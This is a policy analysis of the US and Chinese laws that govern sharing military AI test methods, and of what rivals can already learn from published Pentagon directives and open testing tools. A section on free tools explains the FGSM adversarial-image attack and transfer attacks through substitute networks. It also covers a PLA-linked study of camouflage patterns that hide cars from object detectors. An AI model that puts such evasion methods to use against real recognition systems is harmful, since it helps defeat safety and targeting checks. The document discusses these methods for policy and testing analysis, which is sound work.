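Telling a foreigner controlled information counts as an export, whether the conversation happens in the United States or abroad. So does letting a foreigner inspect equipment that reveals the information. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, in a case that involved giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from an Air Force drone project. He was sentenced to four years in prison.

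At a Track 2 dialogue, an American engineer can safely say that drones should hold fire after losing contact. But saying that a particular American drone stops recognising lorries that appear smaller than ten pixels would probably count as exporting technical data.

These controls do not cover information in the public domain, according to eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*. The public domain includes published books and papers, talks at conferences open to the public, and documents that the responsible agency has cleared for unlimited release. It also includes fundamental research, meaning university research in science and engineering whose results the researchers would ordinarily publish. Researchers lose this exclusion if they accept limits on publication, which a military sponsor may well require for work on a real weapon.

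### Dual-use rules

Many tools for testing AI are civilian. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls their export under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR exclude published information and fundamental research. For other items, whether an export needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it.

The most relevant rule covers military end users, meaning a country's armed forces and organisations that support them. For Russia it requires a licence for nearly everything the EAR cover, but for China only for the goods, software and technology on a particular list. An ordinary program for testing software may not be on any list. An American company could then sell it without a licence to many Chinese buyers, though not to those BIS had restricted by name. But if the company's engineers helped the Chinese armed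 forces test a drone with it, they would be providing a defence service under the ITAR.

Some safety tools are trained models. In January 2025 a BIS rule created an export control category for the weights of some advanced models. BIS never enforced the rule, and removed the category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The ITAR would probably still control a model trained for a weapon, as software directly related to that weapon.

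### A shared test facility

Two rivals might prefer to test software on computers in a third country. Until recently, the American rules had a large gap for such remote testing. BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS also let foreigners use commercial or dual-use software on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

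BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule of 19 November, narrows the gap. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to organisations based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 of these chips. BIS decides applications case by case.

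A centre for testing patrol drones could probably stay below that limit, because a drone's software has to run on a computer the drone can carry. Testing a large language model that advises a headquarters might take more computing power. The operators would also have to watch their network connections because, as Morrison Foerster points out, BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share work and data as if they were one. The rule also applies to existing centres that later start supplying Chinese organisations above the limit.

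The centre's location also affects how its chips are licensed. Singapore would be a natural host, but the chips themselves now need a licence to go there, whatever the centre does, as they do for Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report their transactions. A centre in Geneva would avoid this licence requirement. A centre in China would face a greater obstacle, because BIS attaches conditions about nonmilitary uses and users to licences for chips sent there.

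None of this determines what the two sides may test. An American who helped a Chinese team interpret its test scores could be providing a defence service even if the centre had only ten chips.

### Limits on military contacts

Section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000 bars the Secretary of Defense from authorising any contact between the American and Chinese armed forces that would "create a national security risk" through "inappropriate exposure" of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to any of twelve areas. Zhou Bo of the PLA's Academy of Military Science listed several in China-US Focus, including nuclear operations, surveillance and joint warfighting experiments. Others are military technology transfers, access to Defense Department laboratories, and a general category of other advanced capabilities, which could easily include armed drones.

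The limit bars a meeting about drones only if the Secretary judges that the meeting would create a national security risk. The section also exempts search and rescue and humanitarian operations. The U.S. Code (2020) lists amendments to the section from 2009 onwards, but Congress has kept the basic restriction.

Section 1201 does not apply to contacts with Russia. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress separately banned spending on bilateral military cooperation with Russia, but allowed the Secretary of Defense to waive the ban. Congress has renewed the ban several times since.

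### The Wolf Amendment

The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has included in spending laws since 2011, bars NASA, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Space Council from working bilaterally with China unless they certify beforehand that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology. It does not bind other agencies, including the Pentagon, the State Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it does not apply to meetings that include many countries.

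The amendment could still matter, because OSTP helps shape American AI policy. In 2011 OSTP spent about $3,500 hosting a Chinese delegation, and Congress's auditors concluded that this broke the law. The Justice Department had already advised that Congress could not use the amendment to stop OSTP from conducting diplomacy for the president. A president who wanted OSTP to discuss drone safety with China could rely on that advice, but would probably quarrel with Congress.

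### Classified information

Officials classify information when they expect its disclosure to damage national security. A federal employee who knowingly gives classified information to a representative of a foreign government commits a crime unless the president or the head of the employee's agency has specifically authorised the disclosure.

Military secrets are also subject to the National Disclosure Policy, which sets out what each foreign government may receive. An interagency committee or the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant exceptions. They are supposed to check that the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does. That test suits an ally better than a rival, which is the main party the United States is protecting the information from. It is more practical to remove the secret parts and declassify the rest.

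Much unclassified information is restricted too. The Pentagon often limits who may receive a test report, and an unclassified, unpublished document can still be subject to the ITAR.

### The 2026 and 2027 defence acts

Congress changes many of these rules through the annual defence authorisation act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes no AI provision that would let the Pentagon share test methods with a rival. It describes one that makes receiving them harder, because it bans the Pentagon from acquiring or using AI systems from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research and evaluation, so American engineers could examine a Chinese testing tool that contained AI if they had a waiver.

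The same act continues to restrict funding for researchers who receive support from listed foreign institutions, according to AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*. A university project can therefore lose its Pentagon funding even if it qualifies as fundamental research under export law.

The fiscal 2027 act was not yet law in early December 2026. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared a version the full House had passed with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Senate committee wants to write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons into law, including requirements for testing and a central repository of incident reports. The House Armed Services Committee text also has a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

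A central repository would make it much easier to find failures worth describing to a rival. At present, an official might have to ask several services whether their drones had ever obeyed an outdated order. But a record of every service's failures would also be very valuable to a spy, so the Pentagon would probably guard it closely.

### China's laws

A Chinese officer could more easily accept an American document than give a Chinese one in return. China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, covers national defence and the activities of the armed forces. It also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. An account of a failed PLA drone trial would almost certainly count as a state secret or a work secret.

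China's Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the rules for military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology, services and technical data as well as goods. Like the American rules, it can apply when a Chinese citizen passes controlled items to a foreigner. Only approved organisations may export military products.

Civilian experts in China also face legal risk. China's Anti-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers state secrets and other documents and data that concern national security and interests. A Chinese professor collecting records of drone accidents for a Track 2 meeting may not know whether the collection is legal, and is unlikely to want to risk prosecution.

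The PLA also has strategic reasons for secrecy. Chinese officials argue that the PLA is the weaker force and that openness would expose it further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations*. An exchange that required both sides to hand over equivalent documents might therefore fail even if Washington approved it. The two sides could start with general lessons, which they could write without attaching their own records.

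### Three documents for a Chinese officer

Suppose a Pentagon official is preparing to meet a PLA officer to discuss armed drones that lose their radio links. The official would like to hand over three documents:

- the Pentagon's published policy on testing autonomous weapons
- an unpublished procedure for testing one type of drone, which is unclassified but has restricted distribution
- a secret report of a trial in which that drone carried out an old order after its link returned

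| Document | Rules that govern it | Who could authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Public domain, so export controls do not apply to the text | Nobody needs to approve the document |
| Unpublished procedure | ITAR, the Tiananmen sanctions and the limits on distribution | The office that controls the document and the State Department, with the president if the sanctions apply |
| Secret trial report | All of the above, plus classification and disclosure rules | The Secretary of Defense or the disclosure committee as well, or the president |

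The meeting also needs approval under section 1201, even if the official brings only the published policy. If the Chinese officer asks how to apply the policy to a Chinese drone, a detailed answer could count as a defence service.

The procedure is the hardest of the three to share legally. It is technical data because it explains how to test a weapon on the Munitions List, and a private company that asked to send it to China should expect a refusal. A government agency might not need a license, because the law exempts some official transfers, and a few of those exemptions apply even to countries under the policy of denial. Government lawyers would have to decide whether helping a foreign army avoid accidents qualifies. If it doesn't, the State Department can make exceptions to its regulations in the interest of the US government, but the president would still have to deal with the Tiananmen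 sanctions.

The official could avoid most of this by removing the details about the drone from the procedure. A version that explained how to test any vehicle for delayed, corrupted or missing messages might contain only general engineering principles. Alternatively, the Pentagon could clear the procedure for public release, which would put it in the public domain. Anyone could then read it, including terrorist groups and states that the United States does not want to help.

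Nobody is likely to authorise sharing the full trial report. But an official with authority over the classified information could approve sharing the report's one-sentence lesson, that orders should expire, after checking that the sentence reveals nothing secret.

The answers depend on where the person carrying the documents works. Section 1201 concerns contacts by the armed forces, so a State Department diplomat would not need the Secretary of Defense's approval under it, but the rules on technical data and secrets would still apply. An OSTP official would have to consider the Wolf Amendment. A retired engineer at a Track 2 dialogue could bring the published policy but would need a licence for the procedure.

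### Sharing with Australia and Britain

The same procedure could be sent to an Australian laboratory far more easily. The United States, Britain and Australia cooperate on submarines and other military technology, including AI, through the AUKUS partnership. Since September 2024, an exemption in the ITAR, which appears in Counsel Stack's *General Policies and Provisions*, has let approved organisations in the three countries exchange many defence items and much technical data without a licence. Technologies on an exclusion list still need one.

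The AUKUS partners have exchanged AI models as well as documents. They did so in a trial in England in April 2023, before the exemption, where they also operated drones together and retrained models during flight. The Senate Armed Services Committee now wants a plan to remove unnecessary security procedures that still slow AUKUS down.

Congress can create narrow exemptions from the export rules, as it did under AUKUS for Australia and the United Kingdom, allies that have compatible security laws and will probably fight on the same side as the United States. An exemption for China would have to be different, listing the few things Americans could share and keeping the restrictions on everything else.

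### Barrier or obstacle

Defenders of the restrictions cite the 1990s, when Chinese officers had broad access to American warships, exercises and even manuals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China*. Congress passed section 1201 after learning of Chinese nuclear espionage. Friendly engineers can also give away more than they intend, as the reviewers of the 1996 rocket crash did when they thought they were satisfying insurers.

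Zhou Bo takes the opposite view, calling section 1201 the most damaging long-term influence on relations between the two militaries. A PLA officer has an obvious interest in more access, but the complaint has some merit, because a cautious official could cite a category as vague as "other advanced capabilities" to refuse almost any technical discussion.

The restrictions seem well placed for jamming signals, raw test data and help with a particular Chinese weapon, but they are harder to defend for a short account of a fault that American engineers have already repaired. Even there, officials' incentives may be a bigger problem than the wording of the law, because officials can go to prison for sharing a harmful document but face no penalty for refusing to share a useful one. The US Air Force's 2015 instructions on contacts with the PLA were meant both to encourage and to limit them (FAS,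 2015), so the law does leave room for such contacts when officials have clear orders.

Without waiting for Congress, a president could name an official to approve the sharing of safety lessons, direct the State Department to make exceptions, and report to Congress where the Tiananmen sanctions require it. These steps would be quick, but the next president could reverse them. The American laboratories that worked with China in the 1990s also had official permission, but that did not protect their programme after the Cox report.

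Congress could offer better protection by adding accident prevention between unmanned systems to section 1201's exemptions, which already include search and rescue, and by creating a matching exception to the Tiananmen sanctions. The law might allow only written accounts of repaired faults, with no details of sensors or targets, and require a yearly list of everything shared. It would cover few documents, but officials could approve those without guessing how a future congressional committee would view the decision.

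## How much already reaches rivals through open publication?

China and Russia can already read most of the general rules that the United States and Britain apply to military AI, and download much of the software that American researchers built to test it. American export law does not restrict published material, so sharing it this way needs no agreement or licence. But trial results and pass marks for particular weapons mostly stay secret, and rivals still need engineers who know how to use the software.

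### What Directive 3000.09 tells a foreign reader

The main American document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Pentagon cleared for public release. The 2012 original was the world's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to an article in War on the Rocks by a former official whose office rewrote it. A Chinese officer who wanted to set up a similar system could copy most of the procedure:

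1. Before formal development, three senior officials check that the design lets commanders exercise judgement over the use of force and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that engineers have a test plan and lawyers have done a first review.
2. Before fielding, senior officials check that the weapon has passed realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures, and that trained operators can understand its controls. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.
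3. After fielding, testers collect data and check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features.

The directive is most specific about changes to a weapon. A weapon has operating states, such as patrolling, attacking or flying home, and a "state transition matrix" that describes how it can move between them. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require new trials of the whole system. For example, an update that lets a patrol drone go straight from flying home to attacking adds a transition but no new state, so engineers who tested only the states would miss it.

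Foreign readers can also learn the limits of the directive's rules. Some weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles under an operator's supervision are exempt from the senior review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for any weapon in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch adds that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. A rival state could use the directive as a model for reform or copy its exceptions.

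The directive calls for tests that give "sufficient confidence" and for risks at "acceptable levels", but it doesn't specify whether one mistaken attack in a thousand missions is acceptable, or one in a million. The 2012 version said that tests would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and CNAS (2023) called the new wording a softer requirement. For civilian nuclear power, by contrast, Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, according to Khlaaf and Myers West. They argue that governments have not agreed on a comparable threshold for AI.

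Outsiders also cannot see how strictly the Pentagon applies its procedure. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Publishing the number of weapons that reviewers had rejected or sent back would reveal little about any one weapon and would make the procedure more convincing.

Even Americans have misunderstood the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. War on the Rocks describes Pentagon staff who believed that it prohibited these weapons, but Lawfare explains that it bans no type of weapon and only sets out which ones need extra review. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive covers weapons that select and attack targets without further operator intervention, and CSIS's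 *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had noted years earlier that Pentagon policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". A Chinese officer who compared the official's statement with the directive would have reason to doubt one of them.

### Test manuals, checklists and JSP 936

Other Pentagon publications describe methods in more detail. Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, meaning trials with military users in realistic conditions. A guidebook from February 2025 covers developmental tests, which engineers run while building a system. Both help a team plan its trials, but neither contains results from an American trial.

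The Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit, published in November 2023, turns general principles into questions for a project team. The team uses an assessment called SHIELD to identify risks, record its decisions and keep monitoring the system in use. The toolkit also lists software that can help. A foreign ministry could adopt the questions in a week, but it would not see how any American team answered them, so it could not tell a careful answer from a superficial one.

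Britain's equivalent is the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, sets rules for the whole ministry. This one covers AI in general, including software unconnected to weapons. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* summarises its five principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The JSP also gives guidance on quality, safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life. Part 1, the directive, is public, but Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, has been available only through contacts in the ministry or its laboratory.

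The British rules also show a rival how to assign responsibility. Each major defence organisation has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal, and these officers published a joint report in 2025. A rival could copy this arrangement with very little effort and would gain no military advantage beyond better management.

### How a published rule could change a rival's behaviour

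Rivals can use a published rule as a template. Writing a review procedure from scratch takes years of argument about who should sign and what should trigger a new test. Officials who start from an existing text can limit the argument to the parts that don't suit them.

Open publication can also show that safety is compatible with military strength. Under the directive, minimising failures does not mean eliminating risk "by never engaging targets". When the Pentagon released the text, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said it would help the United States lead in developing and deploying new systems as well as in safety (Edwards 2023). This is a better argument than an appeal to ethics for a commander who suspects that testers want to keep weapons out of service. In his 1962 speech on nuclear locks, John McNaughton similarly told Soviet officers that a strong rival had accepted the inconvenience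 of using them.

Finally, publication gives reformers in the rival's forces something to cite. A PLA engineer who asks for another six months of trials can point out that the Americans require them. Such engineers probably exist. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles by defence experts and found that many worried about whether AI systems were trustworthy and whether China could test them adequately. Published opinions do not show how much influence these experts have. Citing American rules could also backfire, because an opponent can reply that the Americans publish them to slow China down.

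### Looking for American ideas in Chinese and Russian documents

Chinese official texts contain phrases that look American, but most of them have likelier sources.

| Chinese text | What it resembles | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|
| A 2022 paper for UN talks says acceptable autonomous weapons must be secure, credible, reliable and manageable | The Pentagon's 2020 principles, which include "reliable" and "governable" | Xi Jinping's call in 2018 for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable |
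| A 2021 position paper asks for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, and for operator training | The directive's rules on controls and training | Principles on autonomous weapons that countries including China and the United States agreed at the UN in 2019 |
| A 2018 position paper treats being impossible to stop as a mark of unacceptable weapons (a word China added in 2022) | The directive's weapons that an operator can stop | The emergency stop, a much older engineering idea |

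Xi's phrase predates the American principles by more than a year, so it cannot have come from them. American policy could still have had an indirect influence through the UN principles, since American diplomats helped negotiate them and drew on Pentagon policy. Nobody can trace that influence from wording alone, because two militaries that worry about losing control of a drone will both write that drones should be controllable.

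Stronger evidence would be a feature that another country is unlikely to invent on its own, such as separate senior reviews before development and before fielding, or new trials after a change to the state transition matrix. None of the three Chinese papers contains either. Russia told the UN talks that in 2022 its defence ministry adopted a concept for AI-enabled weapons, but its public description is too general to show where the ideas came from. Both militaries may still have copied American procedures into secret rules.

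American language on military AI has spread among allies. NATO's 2021 AI principles include responsibility, traceability, reliability and governability, which match four of the five principles the Pentagon adopted the year before. But allied officials meet often and want their forces to work together, so their agreement does not show that a document alone would persuade a rival.

### American practice in 2025 and 2026

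A rival can also compare the American rules with what the United States does. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46. Under the directive, this office sets standards for realistic trials and decides when changed software needs more of them. Hegseth said that the office duplicated other work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, so weapons may not be getting less testing, but fewer independent staff are checking them.

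Policy also began to put more weight on speed. NOTUS reported that Hegseth told the Pentagon in January 2026 to become an "AI-first" force. The new policy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

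On 5 June President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm while rewriting the policy on a "compressed" timetable (DefenseScoop, 2026). No new text appears to have been made public by early December. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which according to Oliverio is meant to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology (*Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). Two months later, a memo set deadlines for the command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

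In June 2026 the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported to its Chinese readers that a revised American targeting doctrine described a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control (*媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用*, 2026). The article added that people initiate actions under the current rules. A PLA engineer who cites the American directive to argue for longer trials may now hear that the Americans themselves are in a hurry.

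NSPM-11 requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, orders rigorous testing, and plans a test range for national security AI. It also publishes definitions of these terms that any country could adopt. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about the rewrite because he trusted the military to put reliability first. If Congress also put the directive's testing rules into law, as the Senate committee wants, foreign readers would find them more convincing, because no president could order a law rewritten in 90 days.

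NSPM-11 may also reduce what the United States publishes. It directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to standardise their methods for testing AI, and to submit them to two White House officials for review before publication "where appropriate". Some methods may therefore stay classified, as will an annex to the memorandum. The 2023 directive will also change more often. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that it is on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, with a review every year. The United States might therefore soon drop provisions that a foreign ministry had copied from the 2023 text.

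### Free tools for finding faults

Rivals can also use software that the Pentagon paid for. DARPA, its advanced research agency, ran a programme from about 2019 to 2024 called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Its researchers released these resources to the public:

- Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests of attacks and defences
- new work on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM had started
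- APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns designed to fool object-recognition software
- training material from Google researchers on common mistakes in testing defences

One attack in the toolbox comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2014. It changes an image x into a new image x′:

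x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

L measures how wrong the software's answer is. The gradient, ∇ₓL, shows how L changes if each pixel gets slightly brighter, and "sign" keeps only the direction of that change. Each pixel therefore becomes brighter or darker by the small amount ε, whichever makes the answer worse. These effects add up, so if each of 10,000 pixels shifts the software's score by 0.0001, the total shift is 1, which may be enough to change its answer from "fishing boat" to "warship". In the original paper, software labelled a picture a panda with 57.7% confidence, then labelled the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

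Testers, designers and attackers can all use the same formula. A tester raises ε until the software fails, to learn how fragile it is. A designer adds altered images to the training data so that the software learns to label them correctly. An attacker looks for a pattern that will fool the software when painted on a lorry. The attacker needs the network's gradient, which it cannot get from an American drone it has never held. But an image that fools one network often fools another, so the attacker can develop the pattern on a substitute network.

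GARD's results went to the Pentagon's digital and AI office, which runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). JATIC produces tools for testing software that recognises objects in images. DataEval checks a data set for duplicates, odd images and gaps, and for signs that new data no longer resemble the old. The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters images to imitate blur, haze or a different camera and distance. A common interface, MAITE, lets the tools work together.

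These tools could have caught the fault in the imagined drone that mistook a supply ship for a missile boat in haze. Its engineers could have added more and more simulated haze to clear pictures of supply ships and recorded when the labels went wrong. They would have needed their own pictures and camera settings. The public tools contain none from American weapons, which keeps capability leakage low. The recipient can also read and change the code, which reduces the fear of a backdoor.

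As of 2025, anyone could download the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and these JATIC tools. Their open licences let users keep and pass on copies. The Pentagon could stop updating its tools or restrict new ones, but it could not recall the versions that Chinese engineers already have.

### What Chinese military researchers have used

The best-known case involves Llama, a language model that the American company Meta released for anyone to download. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer military questions, and called the result ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban in China.

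ChatBIT was a small project, trained on only about 100,000 military dialogues. The researchers said that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured this. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had put it into service. In a second paper that Reuters found, two researchers at a state-owned aircraft company used Llama 2 to work on strategies for airborne jamming. These two papers show that PLA-linked researchers use American models when they find them useful, but not how often they do so or whether any weapon has improved as a result.

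*FCA* (2022) is a closer match to the tools from GARD. Donghua Wang and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Academy of Military Science, designed a pattern that covers a whole car so that recognition software misses it from many angles. They used images from CARLA, a driving simulator developed largely in Europe and the United States, to attack YOLO, a family of object detectors that began at an American university, and then tested the pattern on other detectors. The tests used simulated cars and a toy, so we can infer little from them about hiding a real tank from a military sensor. But the work shows that researchers at a PLA institution can combine open Western tools with their own ideas. Because they published the result, American engineers can test their own software against it.

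American open models now matter less to the PLA, and restricting them would take little away from it, because the best open models are Chinese. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year that mentioned the Chinese model DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The PLA does not publish all its notices, and those it does publish show what a unit wanted to buy, not whether it worked.

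It is also hard to say which methods are Western. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives the example of deep residual networks, which a team at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing introduced in 2015 and which greatly improved image recognition. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. These figures cover civilian research and do not show what the PLA has used.

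### Whether openness does more good than harm

The case for open publication is strongest for general methods of finding faults. A Chinese team that tests its drone in simulated haze may prevent an accident that would have killed foreign sailors, whether or not the United States knows which team ran the test. Published methods also get more scrutiny than secret ones. When researchers anywhere break a published defence, American engineers learn about the weakness before an enemy uses it in battle.

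The case against publishing these methods is that training a weapon on altered images, like training it against jamming, also makes it harder to deceive in battle. Publication makes the methods available to everyone, whereas a state that gives a document to one government at least chooses the recipient. The United States reveals more through publication than it learns from China and Russia, which publish far less about how they test their weapons.

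The harm a publication does depends on what the rival could do without it. Chinese researchers could work out a standard attack on an AI model for themselves, but not what American sensors record. The Pentagon has published general tools and withheld its data, which seems roughly right.

The main limit on the benefit is that published documents don't convey tacit knowledge. Britain has had difficulty applying its own directive, JSP 936, even though its officials, unlike PLA officers, can call the people who wrote it. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises research that identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and the way people interact with AI. The research concluded that the directive needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations to support it.

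The PLA also seems to think that reading published research is not enough. Alex Joske estimated in *Picking Flowers, Making Honey*, a 2018 report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that the PLA had sponsored more than 2,500 military scientists and engineers to study or work at foreign universities since 2007. The figure covers all fields, and many of the visitors had aims besides learning testing methods. But an army would be unlikely to pay for years abroad if it could get the same knowledge from journals. If the United States wants Chinese engineers to get better at testing drones, it will probably have to let some of them talk to American engineers.

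## What have governments and experts agreed to exchange?

Governments have agreed to exchange very little. Dozens have endorsed principles on testing military AI, but none of these texts requires the United States, China or Russia to share test methods, accounts of failures or data with another country. The most detailed text with Chinese participation came from a Track 2 dialogue, whose members could not commit their governments to anything.

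### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. Two of its ten measures deal directly with assurance. Under one, states should rigorously test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI within well-defined uses and for as long as a system is in service. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should check that its critical safety features still work. Under the other, they should build in safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

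Under these measures, a drone tested for patrolling a strait would need new tests before guarding a harbour. Each state would choose its own tests and pass mark.

In a commentary of the same name, Steene, who helped to develop the Declaration, and Jenks explain that it adds no obligations under international law. The text says that states "should" take the measures, but a shorter list sets out what endorsing states "will" do. They will keep discussing how they develop and use military AI, and release "appropriate information" about how they apply the measures. Each state decides what is appropriate, so a government could keep the second promise by publishing a one-page summary.

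Forty-seven states had endorsed the Declaration by November 2023 (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*), and 58 had by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states first met near Washington in March 2024 and set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. UN Web TV's summary of a side event on the Declaration mentions expert-level exchanges, shared best practices and help for countries with less experience. The participants have published little about which practices they shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone received a usable test method.

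It is also unclear whether the group is still active. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn the Declaration, but it does not seem to have publicised any meeting of the endorsing states in 2026. Working-level contacts may have continued quietly, though under an administration that has opposed most other international talks on military AI.

### Whether exchange among friends can reach a rival

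An exchange between Canada and Portugal would not directly make Chinese or Russian drones over a disputed strait safer, but it could help indirectly. Friendly states can develop a method among themselves, where a leak would do less harm, and then publish it or offer it to a rival. NSCAI recommended a similar order for testing standards. Export customers might also spread the practice to rival states. A country that has learned to ask for evidence of testing may ask a Chinese drone manufacturer for it, which would give the manufacturer a commercial reason to produce it.

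These effects would be slow. A group of friends can also lead other states to form a competing group. Shoker and colleagues describe the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023, as an alternative to the Declaration.

They also suggested in March 2024 that endorsing states exchange the results of evaluations and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Such results show what a model does, with less risk of revealing how its developers built it. States that came to trust each other more could also exchange the prompts their red teams had used.

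This proposal suits a language model that summarises reports for a headquarters, but it suits weapons less well, because what a weapon can and can't do is often what an enemy wants to know. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that even allies are sometimes reluctant to share information about military systems. An exchange that started among endorsing states would therefore probably stay among them, at least for weapons.

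### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which governments attend along with companies, academics and campaigners. China and the United States, the two largest military powers, both endorsed the 2023 call to action in The Hague. The United States endorsed the 2024 blueprint in Seoul, but China did not. Neither endorsed the February 2026 document from A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed it, according to Pandey (2026), in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

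Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that, according to delegates, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint texts. The low number of signatures therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 50 countries objected to the content.

The earlier Seoul blueprint encouraged states to exchange information on good practices and lessons learned, according to REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*. The A Coruña document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, is more detailed. It says states should test each system for defined uses, keep audit trails and set up incident reporting within their own forces. It also says they could share national policies and methods for legal review and risk assessment, hold joint exercises, visit each other's facilities and exchange lessons learned.

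The document only "invites" states to do these things, and it limits the sharing of policies and methods to what is consistent with national security. It also treats incident reports as a national matter, so a military that wrote a report on every drone accident and shared none of them would still be following the document.

The summits may spread more knowledge through their side meetings than through their declarations. For example, a panel on testing at the Seoul summit produced a public report, Helmer's *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024). It stresses that testers must communicate their results to the people who use a system and decide when to use it. Officers from countries that refused to sign any declaration can still read and apply this advice.

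### UN resolutions

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, passed in 2024, asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views on uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026).

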